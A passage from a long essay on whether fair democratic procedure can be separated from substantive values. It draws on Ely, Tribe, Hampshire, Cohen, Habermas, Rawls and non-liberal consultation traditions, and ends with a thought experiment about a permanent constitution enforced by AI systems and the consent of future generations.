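The constitutional scholar Laurence Tribe answered in *The Puzzling Persistence of Process-Based Constitutional Theories* (1980) that a theory of process always depends on a theory of rights. He first pointed out that the Constitution protects some substantive values outright. The Thirteenth Amendment would forbid slavery even if every enslaved person could vote. The First Amendment protects religious worship, whether or not worshippers do well in politics.

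Ely could concede much of this. He called it ridiculous to claim that the Constitution deals only with procedure, and he meant his theory for its vague clauses, not its explicit ones. But the vague clauses may also express values. Claremont Review of Books' *Judicial Statesmanship* points out that members of the Congress that wrote the Fourteenth Amendment often called the Declaration of Independence "organic law". If they meant to write its principle of human equality into the Constitution, a judge who reads "equal protection" as a rule about procedure changes the clause's meaning.

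Tribe next argued that nobody can say what participation people are owed without saying why it matters. If a city wants to evict a public housing tenant who admits she broke the rules, a judge who thinks hearings exist to establish the facts will see no need for one, but a judge who thinks people are entitled to answer the officials who decide their fate will insist on one. Both judges care about process, but they disagree about what the tenant is owed as a person. Voting raises the same difficulty, even after a society has settled who may vote. Districts of equal population seem fair if political equality is the goal, yet the Constitution gives Wyoming as many senators as California.

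The hardest problem concerns prejudice. Pickpockets are a small and unpopular group, and they lose every vote on the law of theft. In some places and times, Catholics likewise lost every vote on laws about religion. Courts cannot distinguish the two groups by counting votes. Tribe argued that courts can protect the Catholics and not the pickpockets only if they have a theory of which groups are exercising important rights.

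Ely's answer was to examine why lawmakers acted. A legislator can understand a thief's interests and still want to protect people's property, whereas prejudice means refusing to see what one has in common with others. This test works for theft but helps less where people disagree about whether something is wrong. As the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman put it, "One person's 'prejudice' is, notoriously, another's 'principle.'" In 1973 Ely wrote that laws against gay sex survived because society found the conduct "revolting or at any rate immoral", although it clearly harmed nobody else. A legislator who voted for such a law might have called this a moral conviction, and a gay man might have called it prejudice.

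Ely had anticipated part of this attack in his 1978 article. He granted that participation is itself a value, but said that judges who protect it are doing something different from judges who place a particular good, such as freedom of contract, beyond politics. He thought participation deserved special treatment because the Constitution is mainly about it, protecting it supports democracy, and courts are far enough outside politics to protect it. This is a fair reply to the claim that all judging is the same, but it does not help a judge decide whether the law against gay sex came from prejudice.

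Ronald Dworkin denied that "democracy" could be a neutral starting point. On what he called the majoritarian conception, a decision is democratic if most people want it. On his preferred constitutional conception, it must also respect the equal status of every citizen. People who hold different conceptions can therefore agree on every fact about a vote and still disagree about whether a law that degrades a minority is democratic. Dworkin wanted judges to argue openly about such principles.

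### Dorf's defence

Dorf agrees with the critics that the Constitution's text does not make democratic participation its central principle. Ely had observed that most of the document describes offices, elections and powers. Dorf replies that length does not show which part is fundamental, since a constitution could describe these things at great length and then make human dignity its fundamental principle in a single closing sentence. The actual Constitution also divides power in ways that often prevent a national majority from getting what it wants.

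Ely also cannot rely on Americans' belief in democracy alone, since that would mean doing what the majority says because the majority thinks we should. Dorf notes that a dictator could likewise claim that people should obey him because he thinks they should. Ely personally favoured democracy on utilitarian grounds, but he kept that argument out of the main text of his book. Dorf thinks he was right to, since Ely had mocked judges who relied on contested philosophy: "We like Rawls, you like Nozick. We win, 6-3. Statute invalidated."

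Dorf's solution is to treat Ely's theory as an interpretation of an existing practice. He compares this kind of interpretation to conducting a Mahler symphony. A conductor who prefers baroque music might enjoy hearing the symphony on a harpsichord, but would still admit that a romantic performance suits it better. Similarly, someone who would rather live under a kindly dictator can admit that the American Constitution makes most sense as a charter for democracy.

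Dorf then concedes that the Constitution is more like Beethoven, whose music falls between two styles. Americans expect to govern themselves, but they also expect courts to protect certain rights from the majority. He breaks the tie by considering what judges are good at. They know about fair procedures and don't have to win elections, so a theory that gives them procedural work may suit them best.

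This is a better defence than Ely's own, but it makes the theory less useful for judging lock-in, because it supports democratic participation only in a society that already values participation. Dorf accepts that an account of a practice can be coherent and still wrong, and that a public can endorse an undemocratic regime. Someone interpreting a locked-in dictatorship could find that obedience is central to both its constitution and its citizens' beliefs. To object, the interpreter would need a reason for valuing democracy that does not come from that society.

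### Abortion and the missing voters

Ely had already tried out part of his approach on abortion. In *Roe v. Wade* (1973), the Supreme Court struck down a Texas law that allowed abortion only to save the mother's life. It held that a right to privacy covered a woman's decision to end a pregnancy. States could regulate abortion after the first three months to protect her health. They could ban it only once the fetus was viable (able to survive outside the womb), and not where her life or health was at risk.

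In *The Wages of Crying Wolf*, Ely (1973) said that as a legislator he would vote for a law very much like the one the Court had in effect written in *Roe v. Wade*. He thought an unwanted child could go a long way towards ruining a woman's life. But in his view the Constitution gave no special protection to either the woman's interests or the fetus's, so the Court had no business weighing one against the other. The Court had reasoned that a fetus is not a legal person. Ely replied that dogs aren't persons either, and a state may still forbid people to kill them.

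This is a very clear case of judging by process, since Ely liked the rule but objected to who had made it. He still had to consider whether women had been able to defend their interests in the legislature. He agreed that very few women held seats there, and that this should count when a law favours men over women. But no fetuses held seats either, and he thought women were not a helpless minority compared with fetuses.

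Dogs, which Ely himself uses as an example, have no seats in the legislature, yet hardly anyone calls them an excluded minority. Anyone who counts the fetus as excluded must therefore already think it has interests that deserve representation. Whether it has such interests is much of what the two sides of the abortion debate disagree about.

In *Democracy and Distrust*, Ely also proposed that courts could strike down laws that disadvantaged women if the laws dated from a time when women had little political voice. The current legislature could then take a "second look" and decide whether to pass the law again. Texas first made abortion a crime in 1854, when no woman there could vote. If a ban on abortion counts as a law that disadvantages women, which is disputed, Ely's proposal would have let Texas's voters decide again without creating a lasting right.

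In 2022 the Court overruled *Roe* in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*. The case concerned a Mississippi law that, as the National Constitution Center explains, banned most abortions after fifteen weeks. According to Bunk's *Rethinking the Liberal Giant Who Doomed Roe at the Supreme Court*, at least four of the five grounds for overruling *Roe* in Justice Samuel Alito's majority opinion rest mainly on Ely's arguments. Verdict's *Dobbs Double-Cross* (2022) criticises Alito for relying on liberal scholars in this way. Alito cited both Ely and Tribe in one paragraph on the weakness of *Roe*'s reasoning.

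History News Network's *3 Law Profs* reports that Alito also addressed women's political voice, writing that the decision allowed women on both sides to try to influence the legislative process. He added that women made up about 51.5 per cent of Mississippi's population but cast 55.5 per cent of its votes in November 2020. On this evidence, women are not a minority, and nobody is keeping them from voting.

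Other scholars start from the same concern with exclusion and reach the opposite conclusion. Alito had asked whether a right to abortion was rooted in American history, and gave much weight to the fact that most states had made abortion a crime by 1868. Women could not vote for the legislatures that passed those laws. *The History of History and Tradition* therefore argues that the democracy *Dobbs* protects entrenches the political inequalities of 1868. This objection is strong on Ely's own terms because, although Mississippi's women could vote for or against the new law's supporters, the Court decided what the Constitution protects partly by consulting laws on which women had no say.

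*Not Lochner!* defends the idea that courts can promote democracy by protecting personal freedoms of this kind. One reason to think so is that a woman who cannot decide when to have children may find it harder to study, earn a living or run for office. A judge who agrees that democratic participation requires more than the right to vote will see abortion as part of the process that Ely wanted courts to protect. Murray and Shaw (2024), in *Dobbs and Democracy*, likewise question the view of democracy that Alito relied on.

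A judge who accepts Ely's theory could treat a ban on abortion in several ways, depending on whom the judge thinks the political process has failed.

| Who lacked a fair hearing? | What the judge would do |
|---|---|
| Nobody, since women vote in large numbers | Leave the ban to the legislature |
| Women, but only when the legislature passed the ban | Strike it down once and let the legislature reconsider |
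| Women, even today | Examine any ban closely |
| The unborn | Leave the ban alone, and perhaps examine permissive laws closely |

Ely's view of *Roe* shifted. In 1992, two days after the Court reaffirmed *Roe*'s central holding in *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, he wrote to the justices responsible that ruling otherwise "would have been a terrible mistake", as *John Hart Ely would disown Comparative Political Process Theory* (Tiojanco, 2024) recounts. He still thought the Court had reasoned badly in 1973. But later decisions had built on *Roe*, and he believed it had helped women towards an equality in keeping with the Constitution's central themes. He worried that his political preferences might be behind this change of mind.

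### Whether judges are the right referees

In *The Ghost of John Hart Ely*, Doerfler and Moyn (2022) say that most scholars now think Ely failed to separate process from substance. Even Michael Klarman, who praised Ely's theory, conceded that nobody could present the protection of minorities as purely procedural. Doerfler and Moyn think Ely remains influential because many liberals share his factual assumptions that judges protect minorities better than legislators do and police elections more fairly.

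The historical record supports these assumptions unevenly. In 1875 Congress banned racial discrimination in inns, theatres and public transport, but the Supreme Court struck down the ban in 1883. Judges with the power to protect minorities also choose which ones deserve protection. In 1886, for instance, the Court extended the Fourteenth Amendment's protection to both Chinese immigrants and corporations. More recently, it weakened federal protection for minority voters and declined to stop legislators from drawing districts to favour their own party, the kind of self-dealing Ely expected judges to prevent.

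Doerfler and Moyn argue that judges can care which party wins even if they never face re-election, and that they share their parties' ideas about what democracy requires. Many conservatives think that asking voters for identification protects elections, while many liberals think it keeps eligible people from voting. A judge cannot settle that dispute without deciding which rule is more democratic, and so cannot be a neutral referee.

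They would rather leave such questions to legislatures, which voters can at least replace. The obvious weakness is that a legislature elected only by men would then decide whether women may vote. They acknowledge this, but their evidence that courts have often made exclusion worse is still a good reason not to assume that judges will correct it.

Scholars outside the United States have extended Ely's ideas into what they call comparative political process theory. Stephen Gardbaum wants courts to act when a government captures independent institutions or a legislature fails to hold the executive to account. Rosalind Dixon wants them to protect a "minimum core" of democracy that includes regular free elections, free speech and the separation of powers. She identifies this core partly from what most constitutional democracies have in common.

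Tiojanco objects that such a list can leave out what a particular people chose. The Philippine constitution of 1987 guarantees citizens and their organisations a part in making decisions at all levels, not only at elections. A judge who assumes that democracy mainly means voting may treat this guarantee as optional, and Tiojanco thinks the country's Supreme Court has done so. His objection supports Tribe's point about participation, because two democracies can both want an open process and disagree about what it must include.

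American judges still use arguments like Ely's. In June 2025 the Supreme Court allowed states to ban certain medical treatments for transgender minors. Democracy Docket's *SCOTUS Says Human Rights Should Be Left to the Same ‘Democratic Process’* reports that Chief Justice John Roberts left the policy to "the people, their elected representatives, and the democratic process". Justice Amy Coney Barrett added that transgender people are not the kind of group that courts should specially protect. Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented because she thought they are such a group and that the Court had abandoned them to politics.

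Ely's theory does narrow a dispute like this one. Judges who accept it can set aside much of the argument about how people should live, and ask whether transgender people can defend themselves in politics and whether prejudice stands in their way. Election results and surveys will help answer the first question. To answer the second, a judge must look outside Ely's theory to decide when disapproval of a group is prejudice and when it is a moral conviction that voters may act on.

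## Stuart Hampshire's rule of hearing both sides, and whether fair procedure is a liberal value

Dorf could defend Ely's theory only for a society that already values democratic participation. The British philosopher Stuart Hampshire thought that one rule of fair procedure binds every society, whatever its people believe about how to live. The rule is to hear the other side, which lawyers call *audi alteram partem*. If he was right, a defender of the process test could object to a lock-in imposed without a hearing, and the objection would not depend on beliefs that only liberals hold.

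Hampshire (1996), in *Justice Is Conflict*, begins with Plato's view that a city, like a soul, is just when reason brings its parts into harmony. Hampshire keeps the comparison but thinks neither ever reaches harmony, because people's memories, languages and loyalties lead them to different ideas of a good life. He therefore separates substantive justice, such as a fair distribution of wealth, from fairness in the way people settle their conflicts. Ideas of substantive justice vary with people's moral outlook, but he argues that fair procedure has a core that stays the same.

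### Councils, courts and the argument in one's head

Hampshire's first evidence is that nearly every society needs certain institutions. Somebody has to judge between people who claim the same property. A ruler needs a council, even if it is only a few advisers, to argue over choices such as war or peace, as the leaders do in the *Iliad*. After a defeat or a failed harvest, people want an inquiry into who was responsible. The detailed rules of these bodies are accidents of history, but no such body is fair unless it hears each side.

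Hampshire sees a cruder form of the same idea in the duel, which gives both fighters an equal chance under known rules. Pushkin died in a duel and Christopher Marlowe in a pub brawl, and he says people have always felt that these are different ways to be killed.

Hampshire's second piece of evidence is the way people think. He says that public argument comes before private thought, whereas Descartes took a solitary man meditating beside a stove as the model of thought. On his account, children watch adults accuse, contradict and decide, and then learn to do the same silently. A woman who makes up her mind fairly is therefore hearing both sides in her head, as a judge would in court.

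Hampshire relies on this second point for his hardest case, a creed that has no place for fair procedure. He argues that even its followers weigh pros and cons when they decide how to advance it, so they already use the norm of hearing both sides. He calls this "a kind of transcendental argument", roughly an argument that someone's own thinking already depends on the thing he rejects.

This argument has a gap, because weighing two considerations is different from listening to two people. A general can think through every objection to his plan without hearing from anyone who objects, and a conscientious inquisitor would study heresy closely in order to refute it. Hampshire shows that both men would reason badly if they ignored the other side, but he doesn't show that they owe the other side a hearing.

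Hampshire thought that even authoritarian rulers need some fair hearings, according to a review in The New York Review of Books (2000) of the short book he made from his lectures. Monarchs set up councils of ministers, popes rely on church courts, and dictators have to listen to their generals and admirals. These examples make it more plausible that the rule is universal, but they also show how little it demands, since a dictator who listens to the admirals may never hear from the sailors. The Senate that sat through two nights over the Corwin Amendment could also say that it had heard both sides. The rule does not settle who counts as a side, which is the inclusion question again.

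The same reviewer doubts that fanatics care about argument at all. Hampshire wrote that even a fanatic knows he must prepare arguments to meet disagreement, and the reviewer asks whether this helps anyone understand the massacres in Rwanda or Algeria. This is a fair objection to Hampshire's account of how fanatics think, but a weaker objection to the norm itself, since people can have good reason to follow a rule that they break.

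Hampshire thought fair procedure could sometimes be overridden. He would accept defeat in a fair vote unless the chosen policy was overwhelmingly evil and destructive. He did not think a policy's popularity made it any less wrong. He valued democracy mainly because it can make sure minorities get a hearing.

### Joshua Cohen's Sunday worship amendment

Hampshire had earlier used the same distinction in a review of Rawls's *Political Liberalism* (1993). He thought people with very different moralities could agree on democratic procedures, but that Rawls was wrong to hope they would also agree on principles of substantive justice. Cohen's *Pluralism and Proceduralism* (1994) calls this position "democratic pluralism" and finds versions of it in Ely and Dahl. Cohen replies that procedural and substantive values are inseparable, so moral disagreement can't destroy agreement on one and leave agreement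 on the other intact.

His best example is a country with several religions, whose citizens all agree to settle their disputes democratically. Everyone can vote and speak freely about politics, and there is no religious test for office. A majority then passes a constitutional amendment that requires everybody to worship on Sunday. People whose holy day is Saturday can still campaign for repeal, so the amendment takes away none of their political rights.

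Cohen asks why the minority would have agreed to a procedure that might do this to them. They think God requires them to keep their day of worship, so they don't regard it as a preference to trade against others. They would be more willing to accept democracy if the constitution protected such matters from an ordinary vote, so agreement on the procedure partly depends on agreement about religious freedom.

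A defender of pure procedure might suggest requiring a larger majority for laws about religion. Cohen answers that this "gives away the game", because the reason to call the larger majority fairer is that it protects religious freedom, which is a substantive value.

Cohen also asks why it is reasonable to insist on being heard. In his summary, Hampshire's position is that people may demand to be heard but not to win. Cohen gives two grounds for the demand. People have convictions they feel bound to express, and giving them an equal say publicly recognizes them as equals. But the first ground also applies outside politics. Someone whose faith obliges her to speak against a law may also feel obliged to preach, fast or keep the Sabbath. And anyone who accepts that all adults should have equal access to politics can hardly argue, when taking part in it, that some people's interests count for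 less.

Hampshire had come close to admitting some of this. In an earlier book, he named five practices that are unjust everywhere:

- slavery
- royal absolutism
- unregulated factory labour
- the denial of fair opportunities to women
- the unlimited accumulation of vast fortunes.

Cohen points out that majority rule could produce any of these if enough people wanted it, and so could bargaining between the strong and the weak. Hampshire must therefore have had in mind a richer procedure, which rules them out by requiring people to justify the burdens they put on others.

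Cohen is less convincing when he extends the argument to Rawls's *difference principle*, which allows inequalities only if they do as much as possible for the worst-off. He says the principle affirms people's equality especially strongly. Perhaps it does, but many people who sincerely accept open elections and equal votes would not see that as a reason to accept the difference principle.

Cohen's main conclusion is that if people who disagree about morality can agree on procedure, they can also agree on substance. He compares them to mathematicians who adopt stricter and stricter standards of proof. The mathematicians will accept fewer theorems, but they will never end up with theorems about even numbers and none about odd ones. Likewise, deeper moral disagreement may leave less common ground, but Cohen denies that only procedure will remain. He acknowledges that a pessimist can accept this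 conditional and conclude that people will agree on neither procedure nor substance.

The argument is strong against Ely and Dahl, who were writing about democracy, but it does not apply to the king's council, which never treated all adults as equals. A defender of the process test therefore has to choose between two duties. A bare duty to hear the other side has support almost everywhere, but a slaveholding senate can satisfy it. A duty to hear everyone as an equal rules out both the Corwin Amendment and compulsory Sunday worship, but it also commits the defender to religious liberty and a belief in equality, so anyone who rejects those values has a reason to reject the procedure too.

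### What Habermas and Rawls concede

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas tried to find equality in the practice of people arguing with one another, whereas Hampshire had looked at a mind weighing reasons. Someone who offers an argument instead of a threat wants the listener to agree because of the reasons. Habermas thinks the speaker thereby presupposes that nobody with something relevant to say is excluded, that everyone may speak and object on equal terms, and that nobody is forcing or deceiving anyone. Real discussions fall short of these conditions, but it would still be odd to claim to have convinced everyone after excluding the people who objected.

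Habermas turns these presuppositions into a test of norms, under which the valid norms are those that everyone possibly affected could agree to "as participants in rational discourses" (quoted in Kędziora 2019, *Habermas and Rawls on an Epistemic Status of the Principles of Justice*). For him, a law is legitimate if all citizens could assent to it in a process of discussion and lawmaking that itself has a legal form.

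Argument needs a second person, so this fills part of the gap Hampshire left, but not all of it. A bishop who argues with other bishops may be committed to treating them as equals, but it is less clear that he must argue with the laity, or that he must argue at all when he could give an order.

In a 1995 exchange with Rawls in *The Journal of Philosophy*, Habermas complained that in Rawls's theory, the imaginary parties to the original position settle the principles of justice before any real citizens have met. The citizens cannot "reignite the radical democratic embers" of that first agreement, because they find its results already built into their constitution. Habermas wanted them to be able to treat the constitution as an unfinished project.

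In *The Liberties of the Ancients and Moderns in Rawls and Habermas*, Hendley recounts that Rawls answered with a question about Rousseau's *The Social Contract*, in which a wise Legislator gives the people a just constitution. Rawls asked whether growing up under it kept their descendants from ever being fully autonomous. He thought they could be, provided they had made its insights their own. Hendley replies that Habermas can't accept this even as an ideal, because Habermas thinks a law is legitimate only if the people who obey it can see themselves as its authors. This matters for lock-in because citizens under a just charter that nobody alive had helped to write might be free by Rawls's standard, while Habermas would think they lacked something even if every clause was right.

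Rawls used Cohen's argument about procedure in his reply to Habermas. Gledhill (2011), in *Procedure in Substance and Substance in Procedure*, divides the reply into two parts. First, Habermas expects good results only from debate that meets ideal conditions, and those conditions have substantive content. Second, legitimacy alone is too weak a standard. A society that judged its laws only by whether they were properly made might gradually become so unjust that its procedures were no longer legitimate either.

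Each of them concedes something, though less than the other wanted. Habermas accepts that citizens cannot make laws as equals unless they already have private rights. He also says that personal liberties are valuable in themselves, not just useful to democracy, though Hendley finds nothing in his theory to explain why. He allows that a well-conducted debate can still reach the wrong answer, but not that philosophers must supply principles of justice from outside the debate. Gledhill, not Habermas, grants that Habermas's procedure relies on the value of autonomy, but leaves open whether people already accept that value whenever they argue.

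Rawls accepts that his principles are proposals, which citizens must test against their own considered judgements, and he leaves it to them whether to write the basic liberties into a constitution. He grants that self-government presupposes private freedom, but insists that private freedom also matters for its own sake. He also holds, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that institutions can be legitimate without being just. But he never accepts that a procedure could be enough by itself.

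Habermas's view is also circular, as an essay in Boston Review illustrates with hate speech. Some people think that a fair debate requires a ban on racist abuse, because abuse drives its targets out of the discussion. Others think that any ban makes the debate unfair. On Habermas's view, only a fair debate can settle the matter, but nobody can tell whether a debate was fair until the matter is settled. Whelan found the same problem in voting on who may vote. Habermas knows about the circle. He describes the rule of law as applying to itself in a spiral, with each generation using imperfect procedures to improve those same procedures. That is sensible for a country whose procedures are already fairly good, but a society that started with bad ones might make them worse.

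### The charge of liberalism in disguise

If every procedure contains some substantive values, critics of liberalism can ask whose values they are. The Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe agrees with Hampshire that political conflict will never end, but she denies that rules of procedure can be independent of it. In her view, every agreement on rules excludes somebody, and people who call their own rules rational are hiding an exercise of power. She still supports liberal democracy, and wants opponents to treat each other as legitimate adversaries as long as they accept liberty and equality for all under some interpretation. But she wants liberals to admit that this limit is a political decision.

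The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre doubted that rival moral traditions share a standard for judging who has won an argument. One person argues about taxes from what people have earned and another from what people need, and they have no common scale for comparing the two. MacIntyre thought a liberal forum handles such disputes by treating each view as a preference, then counting or bargaining. Someone who believes there is a true human good loses something by entering such a forum, even if she wins the vote, because it treats her claim as something she happens to want. On his account, the liberal procedure therefore belongs to one tradition among others, with its own idea of what a person is.

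MacIntyre thought that a tradition could discover its own failure and learn from a rival. But its members would first have to understand the rival's view nearly as well as the rival does, which is a demanding way of hearing the other side. His argument that procedures aren't neutral is more convincing for votes and bargains than for listening.

The American literary and legal theorist Stanley Fish drew the most radical conclusion, that a believer who is sure of the truth and thinks error ruins lives should want to close open debate rather than join it. Liberals invite her to bring her convictions into that debate, where everyone will treat them with respect. Fish replied, much as Stolzenberg did about the Tennessee textbooks, that accepting the invitation already reduces her convictions to one opinion among several.

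Religious critics can add that if God has revealed how people must live, no meeting has the authority to reject it. Giving the believer equal time does not help, because she objects to treating the question as open. Hampshire saw the force of this objection. He observed that a person whose religion condemns all tolerance of contrary views will not put liberty first, and said that liberals like himself should expect "to be found superficial by a large part of humanity".

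The usual answer is that believers disagree with each other, so each has reason to want a rule that protects her when a rival faith is in power. This is a good reason for people who might find themselves in a minority. But Fish's believer can reply that she wants the true faith to govern and sees no merit in treating truth and error even-handedly. Nothing in the idea of procedure will persuade her, so liberals who still insist on a debate have to rely on a value she doesn't share.

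### Consultation and consensus outside liberalism

Fair hearing and liberalism probably did not arrive together, though these critics often assume they did. Hampshire expected people to object that he was merely restating the English notion of fair play, and he answered that the idea of a fair contest has many roots in pagan and pre-Christian cultures. Religious and communal traditions also provide good evidence. The Babylonian Talmud says that Jewish law follows the school of Hillel partly because its members taught their opponents' opinions alongside their own, and taught their opponents' first.

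The Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu described a more political example among the Asante, an Akan people of what is now Ghana. Before colonial rule, the head of each lineage sat on a town council under a chief, and the council talked until it reached a consensus. According to Wiredu, the language had no long-established word for voting. Councillors who had failed to persuade the others only had to accept that the council would act, not agree about what was true or right. Wiredu thought this treated minorities better than majority rule, under which 49 per cent of the voters may have no effect on a decision. He compared the factions to an Akan image of a two-headed crocodile whose heads fight over food even though they share a stomach.

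Wiredu also reported that the Akan would not punish anyone without a trial, and that they tried even a dead man before punishing him symbolically. These practices suggest a thorough commitment to hearing the other side.

The Nigerian philosopher Emmanuel Eze questioned how much of the consensus came from argument. The councillors shared a belief in the ancestors, from whom the chief drew his authority, and this shared belief may explain much of their agreement. If Eze is right, the Akan practice would be harder to copy in a country with no common religion, where a fair procedure is most needed.

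Islam has a tradition of consultation called *shura*. The Qur'an praises believers who consult one another about their affairs and tells Muhammad to consult his followers. According to Muslim tradition, he wanted to defend Medina from inside the town in 625 but gave way to those who preferred to march out and fight at Uhud. Jurists still disagree about whether a ruler must follow the advice he receives and who is entitled to give it, but they broadly agree that consultation cannot overrule a clear command of scripture. So people who regard revelation as settled may still think they must listen to each other about everything it leaves open, including many political questions.

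Neither tradition is liberal, and the differences matter.

| | Akan council, as Wiredu describes it | Classical shura | Liberal democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who speaks | Lineage heads, for their members | Mostly scholars and notables | Any adult, in person or through representatives |
| How it ends | Consensus, without a count | The ruler decides, and jurists dispute whether advice binds him | A vote in which each person counts equally |
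| Individual rights | A right to trial, and others that come with membership of a lineage | Those that religious law grants | Conscience, speech and others that a majority may not remove |
| Exit | Costly, since land and standing come through the lineage | Jurists generally prescribed death for leaving Islam | People may leave any faith or association |

Asante also kept slaves, many of them captives with no lineage to speak for them. A council of lineage heads could therefore hold an exemplary hearing and still exclude the people with the most to complain about, as the American Senate did.

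On this evidence, liberals did not invent the duty to listen before deciding, so someone can appeal to it without assuming liberalism. The claim that every adult is owed a hearing as an individual, and may afterwards refuse to live by the majority's faith, is much more characteristic of liberalism. The Corwin Amendment fails the process test only if we assume at least the first half of that claim.

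Traditions also change. Some modern Muslim writers argue that shura now requires elected parliaments, and Wiredu wanted African states to build a democracy without parties on the practice of consensus. People who come to support equal participation through such arguments have not necessarily converted to liberalism, and may think they are taking their own tradition more seriously.

The last row of the table matters most for a global lock-in. A dissenter in one country can sometimes emigrate, which makes an unequal procedure easier to bear. Under a global lock-in nobody could leave, so people would depend entirely on their voice and their rights.

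### A minimal commitment, openly stated

Some liberals accept the charge that their procedures rest on a moral value, but deny that this makes them partisan in any damaging way. In *The Moral Basis of Political Liberalism*, Larmore (1999) argues that Habermas and Rawls both want political principles to rest on what citizens can agree to, but fail to say plainly why agreement should matter so much.

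In Larmore's account, Locke, Kant and Mill defended liberal government as part of an individualist view of life, in which people should view every custom and creed critically and be ready to revise it. Since the Romantic movement, many thoughtful people have rejected that view. They think some good things, such as belonging to a faith or a place, are available only to those who don't regard their loyalty as a choice. Larmore therefore wants liberals to stop basing politics on individualism.

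But liberals could still insist on individualism, since no political theory suits everybody. Larmore thinks they have a reason not to, because individualism is less basic to them than the belief that principles backed by force should be acceptable to the people they bind. This belief expresses respect for persons. That respect is the reason to seek agreement, so citizens don't arrive at it by agreement.

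Michael Sandel's review of *Political Liberalism* shows why Rawls needs a commitment such as respect for persons. Senator Stephen Douglas had wanted national politics to set aside the morality of slavery for the sake of peace. Sandel asks how Rawls can oppose slavery if politics is supposed to set full moral doctrines aside. Rawls can appeal to respect for persons, which rules out slavery without settling which religion is true. He seems to have accepted that he needed something like it. Forst (2017), in *Political Liberalism*, quotes his statement that a moral conception of justice "must contain its own intrinsic normative and moral ideal", even if it does not come from any wider doctrine.

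A commitment like Larmore's is narrower than a creed. People of different religions can share it, as they can share the belief that all adults are entitled to a say. If one religion governed instead, followers of the others would stand to lose much more. Rules can be more or less partisan, and it is reasonable to prefer one that requires less of the people who disagree with it.

The comparison is less favourable for someone whose faith commands believers to enforce it. Larmore's case also depends on the claim that people who reason freely and in good faith will still disagree about how to live. A believer who blames disagreement on sin or spiritual blindness has no reason to accept this, and may think that respect for her neighbours requires her to save them. Larmore would presumably hold her to the principle anyway, since he doubts that moral rules apply only to people who could accept them.

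Larmore states the commitment openly, as Patten does with his, and this answers Mouffe's complaint that such commitments are disguised. It doesn't help Fish's believer, who rejects the commitment itself.

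## A permanent constitution approved by everyone alive

Fish's believer is a problem for the process test only because she disagrees with her neighbours. Suppose instead that, after years of free debate in which nobody is threatened, deceived or shut out, every living person agrees to a constitution that AI systems will enforce and nobody will ever be able to change. Infants can't agree to anything, but this example leaves them aside for now.

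The imagined constitution has no procedure for amendments, which makes it permanent in a stricter sense than lawyers usually discuss. *Constitutions as Intergenerational Contracts* (Tremmel 2017) quotes Victor Muñiz-Fraticelli's definition of a perpetual constitution as one that has no expiry date and does not provide for its own abolition. A constitution can meet that definition and still allow amendments, as the American one does.

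### If the content is decent

Suppose first that the constitution bans slavery and torture, protects free speech and worship, and guarantees everyone enough to live on. Its founders could give good reasons for making it permanent. Finnveden and colleagues point out that humane values may need some kinds of stability to survive in the long run. MacAskill observes that leaving one's values unprotected might even seem reckless, since a fascist regime could take over later. But he adds that a fascist could make the same argument for locking in fascism.

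The founders might also have made mistakes they cannot see. Nozick's *Anarchy, State and Utopia* (1974) asks readers to imagine cavemen working out the best possible society for all time and then setting it up. Most people smile at this, and Nozick asks whether any of their reasons for smiling also apply to us. This is a good reason for caution, but the worry is about the constitution's content. Nobody forced the cavemen to agree, and someone sure that their constitution was right would have no reason to fear it.

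In his 1784 essay *An Answer to the Question: What Is Enlightenment?*, Kant considered a body of clergymen who swear to keep an unalterable creed and to hold the people to it forever. He called such a contract void, even if the highest powers in the state ratified it, because one age may not prevent the next from correcting its errors. His test for any law was whether a people could impose it on itself. He thought a people could adopt a fixed creed for a short time while it waited for a better one, as long as everyone remained free to publish criticisms.

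The decent constitution does better than the clergymen's creed because it protects free speech. People could publish objections to it for a million years. But Kant expected criticism to lead to reform once enough people were convinced, and under this constitution it never could. Citizens who had proved a clause mistaken would still have to live under it. Kant condemned such arrangements because he believed progress in understanding is the vocation of human beings. Many people would agree, but this too is a view about what is good for people, and a community that values fidelity above discovery might reject it.

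### The people nobody asked

The founders' process also has a gap, since it included only people alive at the time. Suppose 8 billion people consent, and 100 million are then born each year for a million years.

100 million × 1 million = 100 trillion people born later

8 billion ÷ (100 trillion + 8 billion) ≈ 0.00008, or 0.008 per cent

Everyone alive at the signing approved the constitution, but these founders are less than 0.01 per cent of the people it binds. People born later outnumber them after only eighty years.

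If a legitimate process needs the consent of everyone it affects, the constitution fails badly, because people not yet born cannot consent to it. But every other permanent lock-in fails for the same reason, even one that only banned slavery. The test would therefore not help anyone tell a good lock-in from a bad one.

If only the living have to approve a constitution, almost anything can pass. Suppose the founders are offered a constitution under which the police torture thieves. Any of them could be falsely accused, so they all have a selfish reason to reject it. A constitution that makes everyone born after the signing a slave of the founders may get unanimous agreement more easily, because every voter gains and the people who lose do not exist yet. Ely relied on lawmakers having to live under their own laws, and that protection is missing here.

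Jean-Jacques Rousseau raised this difficulty in *Slavery*, a chapter of *The Social Contract*. The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius had argued that if one man can make himself a slave, a whole people can submit to a king. Rousseau denied that a man can make himself a slave, and added that even a man who could do so could not give away his children, because their liberty belongs to them. A father may set terms for a child's welfare while the child is too young to decide, but he may not hand the child over irrevocably. Rousseau concluded that an arbitrary government would be legitimate only if each generation could accept or reject it, and then it would no longer be arbitrary.

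The founders of the decent constitution could reply that they have to decide something. If they leave slavery open, a majority may enslave someone born in five hundred years, who will not have consented to that risk either. No policy has the consent of people who don't exist, so lacking it is hardly an objection to one policy in particular. This is a fair point, but leaving a matter open at least allows later people to settle it among themselves. González-Ricoy (2016), in *Legitimate Intergenerational Constitutionalism*, uses the term sovereignty of future generations for this ability to live under rules of one's own choosing, and warns that constitutions can undermine it. *Constitutions and Future Generations* (2008) finds a fundamental tension in constitutions, because the guarantees that protect later people also limit what they can do.

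### Jefferson's nineteen years

In *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, written in September 1789, Jefferson asked whether one generation has a right to bind another. He believed nobody in Europe or America had raised the question before. He started from a principle he considered self-evident, that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is the right to use something and keep what it produces without owning it outright, as a tenant for life might use an orchard.

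Jefferson argued that a man's natural rights over his land end when he dies, so he has no natural right to make his successors pay his debts out of it. A generation has only the combined rights of its members, so it can't bind its successors either. Jefferson compared the relation between generations to that between independent nations. He imagined that Louis XV and his contemporaries had borrowed a fortune from Genoese bankers and spent it on food and drink, leaving the next generation to pay the interest for ever. He thought the next generation would owe nothing.

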